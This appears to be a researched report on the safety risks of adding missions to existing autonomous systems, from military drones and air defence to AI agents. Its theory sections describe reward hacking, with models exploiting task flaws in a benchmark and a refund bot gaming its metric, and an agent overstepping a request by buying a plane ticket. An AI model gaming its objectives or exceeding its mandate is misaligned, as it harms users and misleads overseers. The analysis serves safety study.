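# Safety consequences of adding missions to an existing autonomous system

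## What it means to add a mission, and why operators do it

The US Army designed the Patriot air defence system to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles, and later also used it against short-range ballistic missiles. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the designers expected Soviet targets over Europe flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected a battery to run for only a few hours at one site.

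Organisations often give a working autonomous system another job because this looks cheaper than getting a second system. The added job can change what the system is able to do, how it ranks its goals and how it fails. People who checked the system for its original job may not have looked for these changes.

### The terms

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a Patriot battery whose control station is in automated mode and a customer-service program that issues refunds by itself. Automated control functions inside a machine that people otherwise operate can also count, such as software that brakes a car. Official definitions are often narrower. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US policy directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can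 select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is watching and can override it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the AI company OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, favors a scale over a yes-or-no test, based on how difficult the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises and how far it can work without help. Adding a mission tends to make the goals and surroundings more complex even if nobody loosens the supervision.

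A *mission* is a job that people expect the system to do, such as surveillance, missile defence or answering customers. People build it into the system as an *objective*, a measurable goal in the system's design, training or instructions. "Defend the airfield" might become "intercept any object whose speed and path match those of a ballistic missile", and "help customers" might become "close each request within one conversation". The objective usually misses part of what people meant by the mission, and a second mission needs its own objective, which is likely to have the same problem.

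The *action space* is the set of actions the system can take. An assistant that can only read a calendar and send invitations has a small action space. Connecting it to a payment service also lets it spend money.

When two objectives conflict, a *priority rule* determines which one gives way. The rule may be a set of weights (a delivery robot accepts a minute's delay in exchange for half a metre more clearance), a fixed order, or a hard limit such as a spending cap. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example of a fixed order from telephone software. A customer has two functions for handling a busy line: B1 offers voice mail and B2 forwards the call. B1 applies under condition E1 and B2 under condition E2, and B2 has the higher priority. When both conditions hold, only B2 acts, although anyone reading the description of B1 would expect voice mail. Without the priority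 rule, the engineer who adds B2 would have to change B1's condition from "E1" to "E1 and not E2". The rule makes that edit unnecessary, but it also means that a new function can change what an old one does without anyone touching the old one's code.

That is a *feature interaction*: behaviour that appears only when two functions operate together, though each works alone. Zave intended the busy-line example to be harmless, and she stresses that some interactions are useful, but others are plainly bad. In one of her examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on do-not-disturb. When Alice rings Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because do-not-disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. In another, Bob writes to Alice anonymously through a remailer, then sets an automatic holiday reply, which goes to her from his real address. A textbook definition that *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and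 colleagues, 2026) quotes also requires that people cannot easily deduce the joint behaviour from the single features. Two of the causes Zave lists seem to apply most directly to added missions: functions compete for a shared resource, and functions rely on assumptions about technology that later changes.

A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. An air defence system can miss a real missile or fire at a friendly aircraft, and a setting that makes one less likely may make the other more likely. The Department of Defense directive defines failure relative to what the system is meant to do. Letting a ballistic missile through was therefore not a failure for a battery whose only job was to stop aircraft, but the same behaviour from the same equipment became a failure once the Army added the mission of stopping ballistic missiles.

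*Requirements creep* is growth in what a system must do after its sponsors have fixed the design or the budget, such as when someone requests a second radar after a drone program has been funded. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2016) uses the phrase for "unplanned changes in program requirements". A mission that an operator adds on purpose, with new funds and a new schedule, is therefore not creep, although it may cause much the same engineering problems.

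### Three situations that people confuse

The Patriot gained a mission while in service. Its list of targets has kept growing, and according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, newer variants can also engage loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before they strike. The Predator drone gained a mission too. It entered operations in 1995 as a surveillance aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* recounts how its backers soon added a laser designator for marking targets and then Hellfire missiles. Crews fly the Predator remotely, so it is not an autonomous system in the sense used here, but it acquired its second mission in a typical way.

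A system's function can also expand during development. Most of the current and former US military service chiefs interviewed for GAO's *Defense Acquisition Process* (2015) were worried about this. They said that acquisition officials changed or added to their requirements after receiving them, which made the system more capable and more expensive.

Finally, designers may plan for several missions from the start, as they did with the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. Its planners tried to meet the needs of the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and of foreign partners, with one core design, and aimed for 80 percent commonality among the versions (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013, *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?*).

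These situations differ in what people can still change. Once a system is in service, the hardware is built, the operators have formed habits, and the safety checks on file cover the old mission. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Patriot's control computer still used a 1970s design with limited numerical precision. During development, engineers can still change the design and most of the testing has yet to be done, so problems are more likely to cause delay and expense than an accident. When designers plan for all the missions together, they can negotiate the conflicts openly, though they may settle on a compromise that suits nobody very well.

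So evidence carries over only partly. A study of joint fighters can show how hard it is to reconcile different needs in one machine, and that difficulty remains when the needs arrive one after another. But it has little bearing on outdated safety checks, because a new design has no old checks to rely on. An accident after a change in service is limited as evidence about new designs, because it may expose an outdated assumption that a designer who knew of both missions would never have made.

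General-purpose AI models blur the division between building a new system and adding a mission to an existing one. The developer releases a model without a fixed list of jobs, and other companies then build products on it. A company may consider its product a new system even though the product also adds a mission to the existing model.

### The cost argument

Operators have reasonable grounds for adding a mission to hardware they already own. The crews know the controls, the mechanics have the tools and parts, and some authority has already approved a version of the system. A second system would need all of this again and would probably arrive later. Delay can matter more than money, particularly in a war. The Predator got its new equipment much faster than a routine development program would have delivered it.

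Planners of joint aircraft make a similar argument: they expect to avoid duplicate research, development and testing, and to gain economies of scale in production, operation and support. RAND, which did the fighter study, also counts a common pool of spare parts among the savings. An earlier approval can carry over too. Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon does not need a new senior approval if an earlier one covers it, but the earlier approval does not cover a substantially different set of missions.

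US procurement policy has at times ranked modifying an existing system above developing a new one. The Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2003) gave officials a ranked list of ways to meet a military need. Buying or modifying commercial products came first, then producing more of an existing military system or modifying it, and then every kind of new development program. The policy section of its replacement, the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), has no such ranking, but it favours modular designs that allow upgrades and continuous, incremental improvement.

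The Department of War's (the Defense Department's newer name) November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* puts speed first and accepts more risk in return. It calls for fewer test managers and more testers. It would also replace the formal analysis of alternatives, a study that compares different ways of meeting a need, with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology. The strategy is not specifically about added missions, but an analysis of alternatives is an obvious place to compare a modified system with a separate one, and a demonstration of the modified system alone would not make that comparison.

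Over the whole life of the equipment, adding the mission saves money if

cost of modification + cost of retesting + cost of lost safety margin < cost of a second system.

Planners can usually get a price for modifying the existing system and an estimate for a second one. Retesting and lost margin are harder to estimate, and a comparison that omits them will tend to favour the added mission.

Retesting can grow faster than the system does. The Department of Defense directive requires testers to look for new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can be in, and provides for extra tests of each. Under the directive, a change to the state transition matrix, a table of the system's ability to move from one state to another, may also require new operational testing of the whole system. With ten states the table has 100 entries, and an eleventh state adds 21 more.

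AI agents raise another problem because they take many actions in sequence, and rare errors compound, as Shavit and colleagues point out. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. Good results from testing each new function separately are therefore weak evidence that the system can do the whole job.

Safety margin is the gap between what a design can withstand and what its job requires. A faster target or a longer shift can use up that gap even if no part changes, and the loss doesn't show up as an expense. Human supervisors' attention is also a margin. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have less time to consider each one, and a second mission may well give the same supervisors more decisions to approve.

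RAND lists several drawbacks of joint aircraft, including greater complexity, more technical risk, and weight or functions that some versions do not need. Relying on one design is also risky because a single flaw can ground the whole fleet. Similarly, an operator that uses one system for two missions can lose both at once.

A second system is not the safe choice by default, because a new machine has no service record, its crews are inexperienced, and the two systems can get in each other's way. The old system's years of service are evidence that it can do the new job safely, as long as that job resembles the old one.

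### How a language model gets a new mission

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds a product around it, and the user who gives it a particular task. Between them, they have three ways to give the model a new mission.

One way to add a mission is to connect a new *tool*, an outside function that the model can call, such as a payment service or a file system. The model stays the same, but its action space grows. In a hypothetical case from the white paper, a user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A model that could only write recipes could have made the same misjudgement without costing the user any money. The action space can also grow by more than the list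 of tools suggests. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent with permission to send e-mail could persuade a person to do something that the agent is not allowed to do itself.

Adding a mission through new instructions is easier still. The deployer writes a *system prompt*, a standing text that the model receives along with the user's messages, and can add a line telling a support assistant to also sell upgrades. This changes the objectives but not the model or its tools. Often the priority rule changes too, without anyone writing it down. If the prompt does not cover the case where a customer with a complaint is also a good sales prospect, the model's response depends on tendencies it learned in training.

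The remaining route is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on data for a particular task. Some training methods use a *reward signal*, a score used to make some outputs more likely than others. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its behaviour on the old missions may change too, and earlier tests were run on a slightly different model from the one now in use. Shavit and colleagues treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as sharing the developer's responsibilities.

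The routes also differ in how easily an operator can reverse them. Disconnecting a tool or deleting an instruction restores the earlier configuration but doesn't recover money already spent. Undoing fine-tuning means returning to a saved copy of the earlier model. Products often combine all of these changes in one release, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

### What each kind of evidence can show

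How relevant a case is to added missions depends on whether the system was already in service, whether the motive was to save money, and whether the investigators or only a later reader linked the harm to the new mission. GAO's Patriot report records the change of targets but does not give cost as the reason.

Theory can show what must follow if a system has certain properties, for example if it pursues a fixed objective and someone enlarges its action space. Finding out how many real systems have those properties requires empirical evidence.

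Audits track money, schedules and requirements, sometimes across dozens of programs, and mostly mention safety only in passing. Their samples can be small, and GAO described the nine cases in its 2016 review as non-generalizable. Their findings also depend heavily on what the auditors count. When GAO checked the service chiefs' complaint against all 78 major programs, it found that growth in high-level requirements was rare, and that the detailed technical requirements that add time and cost mostly emerge after development starts. Auditors also cannot observe how the alternative to a program would have turned out. Nobody has built the same aircraft both jointly and separately, so RAND had to compare cost growth in joint and single-service programs.

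Accident investigators can trace a chain of causes in great detail. In the Patriot inquiry, for example, GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the system's programs and selected machine instructions. But accident reports cannot show how often added missions cause harm, because investigators rarely report on systems that took on new missions without incident.

Experiments on AI models come closest to isolating the effect of an added mission, because a researcher can take one model, add one tool, instruction or round of training, and compare its behaviour before and after. Their main weakness is that laboratory conditions differ from ordinary use. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the complete agent in conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, but many experiments are simpler than that.

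Companies' accounts of their own products cover large numbers of real users, which experiments lack. But the company decides what to publish, and it has usually changed several things at once. Such an account can establish that a product's behaviour changed after a release, and sometimes what the company's engineers believe caused the change.

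## What theory predicts when an objective or an action is added

### Adding an objective to a weighted score

Suppose a survey drone chooses between two routes by scoring each one as survey value minus 2 times risk. Route 1 has a survey value of 5 and a risk of 1, so it scores 3. Route 2 has a survey value of 7 and a risk of 2.5, so it scores 2, and the drone flies route 1. The operator then gives the drone a second mission of delivering parcels, and adds 0.8 times the number of deliveries to the score. Route 1 allows 2 deliveries and route 2 allows 5, so the scores become 4.6 and 6. The drone now takes the riskier route, even though nobody has changed a safety setting.

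The risk weight is still 2, but its effect depends on the total value of the rewards weighed against risk. Route 2 now offers 2 more units of survey value and 3 more deliveries, together worth 4.4 points, for 1.5 more units of risk. The risk weight must therefore exceed 4.4/1.5, or about 2.93, to restore the old choice. Before the operator added deliveries, any weight above 1.33 was enough. The operator could also restore the old choice by keeping the risk weight at 2 and setting the delivery weight below one third.

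Raising the risk weight to 3 to correct for the second mission also changes how the drone does the first one on days with no deliveries. A third route with a survey value of 8 and a risk of 2.4 beats route 1 by 3.2 to 3 under the old weight but loses by 0.8 to 2 under the new one. No single risk weight can restore all the old choices unless deliveries rise in step with risk. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) warns that changing the reward function of a system in service calls for extensive evaluation because the change may introduce new risks, and the same reasoning applies to changing a weight.

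### Fixed orders and hard limits

A fixed priority order avoids the arithmetic. But if survey value ranks above deliveries, deliveries only matter when two routes have exactly the same survey value, which almost never happens. Risk is also hard to place in the order. If it comes first, the best choice is to stay on the ground. If it comes after survey value, the drone flies route 2 without comparing the risks.

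Saisubramanian and colleagues relax the order of objectives with *slack*, the amount of performance on the main objective that the system may give up to do better on a lower one. In their example, a robot must push a box across a room as quickly as possible, but the fastest path crosses a rug and dirties it. With some slack, the robot can go around the rug. They prefer slack to weighting the objectives because time and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units, and because weights need careful tuning and may not guarantee anything about the main task.

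Suppose the drone's objectives are ranked as survey value, then risk, then deliveries, with a slack of 2 on survey value. Both routes qualify, and the drone picks route 1 because it is less risky. Adding deliveries at the bottom of the list doesn't change that choice, but the drone serves delivery customers only when they are on the way. With a slack of 1.9, route 1 no longer qualifies and the drone flies route 2. Somebody still has to choose the slack, and a small error in it can have a large effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, adds that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it puts the task first.

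A hard limit on risk rules out only the routes that exceed it. If the drone may never accept a risk above 2, it can't fly route 2 however many parcels are waiting. Among the routes within the limit, risk doesn't affect the drone's choice unless the score also penalises it, and an added mission gives the drone more reasons to operate close to the limit.

It can also be impossible to meet every limit at once. If the delivery contract requires at least four deliveries per flight, neither route satisfies both the contract and the risk limit. The designer has to decide in advance what the system should do in that case. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one planning method in which the system asks a person which restriction it may relax, and another in which it stops working if it cannot avoid the side effect. Stopping is fine for a vacuum cleaner, but a drone above a town may have nowhere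 safe to stop. Stopping can be a nuisance even on the ground. Self-driving cars in Boston that were instructed not to run into obstacles got stuck when seagulls refused to move, until engineers taught the cars to edge forward. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) examines another option, which is to relax the requirements automatically while the system is running.

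Language models often have no explicit rule of any of these kinds. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, represent a model's priorities as a graph, with an arrow from each instruction or value to those it outranks. The arrows can change with the context, and they can form a circle in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Neither a fixed order nor a weighted score can reproduce a circle. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of unread e-mails without senders' names, and then asks who sent one of them. The model cannot follow both instructions, and nobody has specified which takes priority. An operator who adds a mission through the system prompt adds another point to this graph, usually without specifying what it outranks or what outranks it. The graph describes the problem, but Tang and colleagues leave open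 how to measure the priorities.

### When an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

In some cases an extra reward is provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often add small rewards along the way to speed up the learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards leave the best *policy* unchanged, a policy being a rule that picks an action in every situation. An added reward is guaranteed to do so in every environment only if it has the form

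F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

F is the extra reward for a single step, in which the program takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. Φ, the *potential*, gives every state a number. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9 now. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so the extra reward depends only on where the step begins and ends.

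This works because most of the extra reward along a path cancels when summed. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, which leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term that shrinks towards zero. All policies that start from s₀ therefore receive the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

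Any other form of added reward changes the best policy in some environment. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, explains this in terms of loops. Without discounting, a reward based on a potential adds up to zero around any loop, whereas other rewards may give the program a net gain for going in circles. Klassen's example is a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each trip back and forth then earns 1 point, so repeating it indefinitely eventually earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, the researchers rewarded a program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

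A real second mission rarely has the required form, because its purpose is to make the system do something different. Deliveries added 1.6 points to route 1 and 4 points to route 2. A reward based on a potential would have added the same amount to both, and the drone would have kept flying its survey routes, delivering only what was on the way. In the version of the theorem without discounting, a designer could not get around this by making the number of parcels delivered part of the state and using a potential that rises with each parcel. Every flight ends in the same final state with the same potential, so the drone would lose on landing all the extra reward it had gained for deliveries.

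A second mission does not always change the best policy. For example, the drone's choice between the two routes stays the same if the delivery weight is below one third. But the designer has no general guarantee of this and has to check the particular environment. Behaviour can also change even when the best policy does not. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the usefulness of such a reward in training depends on the program's initial estimates of how good each action is. Two programs with the same best policy may therefore behave differently if training ends before either has found it.

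The theorem has little bearing on language models. It compares the best policies for a fixed set of actions in a fixed environment, while fine-tuning generally stops well short of the best policy. A new tool changes the set of actions, and a new line in a system prompt doesn't involve a reward at all. When a company adds a reward signal to a model's training, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update of its chatbot model GPT-4o, it cannot use the theorem to predict which old behaviour will survive.

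*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward for an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer is, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to prefer in the training data, and α is the weight on acceptability. The paper constructs a simple case in which training on this reward makes acceptable answers less common, even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability well during training.

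### Adding an action

If the objective is correct, adding an action cannot lower the best achievable score, because the system can always ignore the new action and do what it did before. This is probably one reason why connecting another tool to a working system seems safe. However, the system's actual score could still fall, because a system with limited training or computing time may find it harder to identify a good choice among more options.

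The argument fails when the objective is imperfect. Consider a customer-service program whose objective is to close as many requests as possible within one conversation. At first it can only explain repairs, which closes 70 percent of requests and is worth an average of 6 dollars per request to the company. The company then adds a refund tool. Refunds close 95 percent of requests but are worth an average of only 2 dollars per request. The program starts refunding everyone, which raises its score but lowers the value to the company. If the objective had been the value to the company, the program would have kept explaining repairs and the new tool would have done no harm. The objective was already flawed, but the flaw had no effect while the program had only one action available.

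Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this problem in general terms in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in objective, or *proxy*, hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values all three equally but rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner either agrees or is indifferent.

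Now suppose the owner unlocks a cellar that the robot can also clean, and that the owner values as much as each of the other rooms. The proxy still covers only the attic and the bedroom, so it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the kitchen and the cellar, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The new action has made a safe proxy hackable without any change to the proxy. More generally, adding actions can create such reversals but cannot remove existing ones, since all the old policies are still available.

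Skalse and colleagues also show that unhackable proxies are rare. If the system may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or is indifferent among them all. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive. The criticism has some merit, because a proxy can count as hackable on the basis of two policies that no training process would ever produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest looking at limited optimisation instead.

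*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

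The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then produces about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes. Its score on that objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

In this calculation, the floor at zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The safety of people under a drone's flight path seems to be such an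 attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss added missions, but their model can be applied to them in two ways. A new mission may help by adding a neglected attribute to the objective. If the recommendation system's objective covers three of the four attributes, the same calculation gives a total of 17.3. But a new mission also tends to bring new things to care about, such as the privacy of people whose gardens the drone lands in, and its objective will probably omit some of them. One remedy in the paper is to forbid the system to change anything its objective omits, which is difficult when the omissions are numerous and partly unknown. Another is to revise the objective regularly, before the system has changed the world very much.

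In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such effects in simulations. They trained programs on nine deliberately flawed objectives in four settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. When they made the programs more capable, mainly by using larger models, performance on the true objective fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic task, they rewarded high average speed when the true aim was short commutes. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger models stopped it on the ramp. This kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

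In one test, Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding the traffic program's acceleration choices to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the flawed score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This fits the refund example, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single traffic simulation and more precise acceleration is hardly a new kind of action. None of the programs was in service, cost was not a motive, and Pan and colleagues do not apply the result to added missions. Greater capability was also not always harmful. In the Atari game, one flawed objective rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger models generally did better on both that objective and the real game score.

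*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) helps explain why a proxy can be useful for a while and then become harmful, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. It represents everything a program could do as a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may at first raise the true reward too. Each time training reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Adding actions changes the shape of the solid, so training that was harmless before may become harmful.

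*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links the problem's severity to extreme errors. If very large gaps between the proxy and the true goal are common enough, pushing for higher proxy scores first stops helping and then makes things worse. A tool that is reliable on most days could still have this effect if it occasionally produces a result that the proxy greatly overrates.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence from tool-using language models, which exploited flaws in their tasks more often when the tasks were harder or formed longer chains. Some models that never exploited flaws in the standard tasks did so in harder versions. However, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of exploitation by 87.7 percent without reducing task success. A larger action space therefore doesn't have to lead to bad behaviour, provided that someone looks for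 the loopholes and closes them.

### When functions interfere with each other

Feature interactions, like those in Zave's telephone examples, can cause trouble even when every objective is sensible. Computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, which made it possible to add new functions to a basic service. Zave writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3, a base plus one feature after another. According to Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, the drawback is that the interactions stay implicit in the rule for combining the features.

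*Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) gives the example of a customer who subscribes to do-not-disturb, which blocks incoming calls, and to call logging, which records them. Both features work if logging comes first, but if do-not-disturb comes first, it blocks calls before they reach the logging function, and the log stays empty.

Some conflicts have no such solution. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) calls two features conflicting if engineers can add either one to an existing system but no possible system has both. The drone's risk limit and its four-delivery minimum conflict in this sense, at least while the drone has only two routes. Engineers would have to change one of the two requirements.

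The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of functions. With n functions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and if each function can be on or off there are 2ⁿ combinations. Adding a sixth function therefore raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15 and combinations from 32 to 64. Testers can cover every pair with far fewer tests than there are combinations, but those tests can miss problems that occur only when three or more functions interact.

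Most pairs of functions are probably harmless, because two functions that share nothing cannot affect each other. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) looks for interactions in software through the parts of the program that features share, such as variables. Functions that share something interact only if one changes something that the other relies on. For example, if one drone function records flight hours and another turns on the lights at dusk, both read the clock but neither sets it, so they don't interfere.

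In a machine, functions also share things that may not appear in the code. The survey mission needs the camera to point at the fields, while the delivery mission needs it to point at the landing spot. Carrying a heavy parcel drains battery charge the drone needs to fly home. Software that recognises house numbers can take up processor time and delay the software that avoids obstacles. The missions also share a human supervisor, who may have to deal with a failed delivery just as the survey mission raises an alarm.

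Checking pairs of functions is not always enough. If three functions each draw 40 percent of the available power, any two can run together but all three cannot. The 2019 software paper argues that checking pairs will also find interactions among three features. This may well be right for shared variables, but it is not true for a resource with a fixed total, such as power.

Engineers can make such dependencies visible by writing an *assume-guarantee contract* for each part of a system, stating what the part will do and under what conditions. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) uses such contracts for an aircraft that steers itself from the gate to the runway. The parts fit together only if the rest of the system and its surroundings satisfy each part's assumptions. For example, a drone's return function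 might guarantee a safe flight home on the assumption that the drone weighs less than five kilograms. If a parcel brings the weight to six kilograms, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the return function has not changed. The method only works for assumptions that someone has written down. Pinto and colleagues also caution that new requirements may force radical changes to a system's architecture.

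Nobody seems to have good figures on how many pairs interact in practice. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) studied an e-mail system in which 10 features, or 45 pairs, produced 27 interactions. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) used a version with seven optional features and ten known unwanted interactions, including one in which the recipient's program forwards an encrypted message unencrypted. These numbers are high, but the 2011 researchers chose the e-mail system partly because it was known to have realistic and unintuitive interactions. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild: The New Feature-Interaction Challenge* concludes that researchers know too little about which kinds of interactions occur in real systems.

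*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the counting argument to AI agents. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T−1)/2 aspects of quality that matter, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. Connecting each new tool takes about the same effort, but checking it against all the existing tools takes more each time. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects it covers approaches zero as tools are added.

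The result is about the long run, so an operator can't infer much from it about going from three tools to four. If α is small, the problem also takes longer to appear. Wang and Huang also conclude that the agent's behaviour gets steadily worse as the evaluated share falls. This conclusion is less well supported, because they prove that incomplete evaluation distorts how an agent divides its effort, but not that less evaluation always means more distortion. In their model, an agent that nobody evaluates at all would divide its effort exactly as its owner wants. They propose a direct test, which is to give the same model more tools and measure the quality of its work on aspects that the evaluation leaves out.

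## Audits of multi-mission acquisition programs

Functions that share an aircraft compete for weight, power and testing time, and auditors of US military programs have recorded some of the results. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reviewed ten unmanned aircraft programs, eight for aircraft and two for payloads, the sensors and other equipment an aircraft carries. Estimated development costs had grown by more than $3.3 billion, or 37 percent, since the first estimates. GAO attributed this largely to changes in requirements and designs after development began.

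Nearly $2.7 billion of the increase came from the Air Force's Global Hawk. GAO's figures imply that the combined cost of the other nine programs grew by only about 8 percent. Five of them grew in cost by 60 to 110 percent and three by 5 percent or less. The remaining program, a radar, became 23 percent cheaper, mostly because canceling another aircraft that was to carry it removed many of the radar's requirements.

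These totals do not separate added missions from other changes. The Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, cost 32 percent more per aircraft than planned, partly because the Air Force added requirements for missiles and a digital engine control. But the cost of the Army's Shadow drone rose by 28 percent largely because engineers had to upgrade the airframe to carry a data link that Congress had mandated, which is not really a new mission. In *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony to Congress, Sullivan (2010), the GAO director responsible for the review, adds that many of the programs started with unclear requirements, immature technology and unstable designs, so their costs might have risen even without any additions.

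The Marine Corps avoided more than $180 million in development costs by buying the Army's Shadow reconnaissance drone and not modifying it. The Navy also expected to save time and money by using the Global Hawk airframe for maritime surveillance, but it still planned to spend over $3 billion on development. Much of that was to fit a radar that already worked on fighter aircraft but had the wrong size and shape. The difference in cost suggests that reuse is cheap when the new job is nearly the same as the old one. Both services reused a system partly to save money, and GAO linked neither program to any accident.

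### How Global Hawk grew

Global Hawk is a surveillance aircraft with automated flight control that can fly at high altitude for more than a day. Operators on the ground can change its route and direct its sensors. The missions the Air Force added concerned its sensors and did not give it more autonomy.

The program began in 1994 as a demonstration, and its seven demonstrator aircraft later supported combat operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. In March 2001 the Department of Defense approved development and limited production of a similar model, now called the RQ-4A. The Air Force planned to buy 63 and gradually add better sensors to the same airframe. Each aircraft would have a single mission, either taking images or collecting signals intelligence (intercepting radio and radar transmissions).

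A year later, the department restructured the program around a larger model, the RQ-4B, which could do both jobs on one flight. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), the new model was to carry 3,000 pounds of payload instead of 2,000, and its take-off weight rose from 26,750 to 32,250 pounds with the same engine. In December 2002 officials partly reversed the decision because of the expense and gave only some of the RQ-4Bs both missions. By then the planned fleet had shrunk to 51 aircraft, 44 of them RQ-4Bs.

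Program officials had expected the RQ-4A and RQ-4B Global Hawk to have a lot in common, but the two models ended up sharing only about 10 percent of their design. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) quotes the Air Force's explanation to Congress that the fuselage, tail and landing gear had needed more extensive changes than expected. Production of the RQ-4B started in July 2004 without a prototype. Within a year, officials authorised more than 2,000 changes to 1,400 engineering drawings, and more than half of the changes were major, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006). The company making the tail scrapped seven of its first eight main structural parts because of design changes and manufacturing faults.

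Testing also overlapped with production. The Air Force planned to buy almost half of the RQ-4Bs before flight-testing a production model. It was building the larger aircraft to carry a new radar and signals intelligence sensor, but by the time testers finished with the radar, the whole fleet would have been built or ordered. If the sensors turned out to need more space or power than the aircraft had, it would be too late to change the design cheaply.

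In April 2005 the Air Force reported to Congress that the purchase cost per aircraft had risen 18 percent above the 2002 baseline. GAO put the increase at 31 percent because it counted $400.6 million for sensors and other equipment that officials had moved to an account for modifying aircraft after delivery. The Department of Defense partly accepted GAO's criticism and calculated an increase of 22.5 percent. An increase of 25 percent or more would have required the Secretary of Defense to certify that the program was essential and that no cheaper alternative existed.

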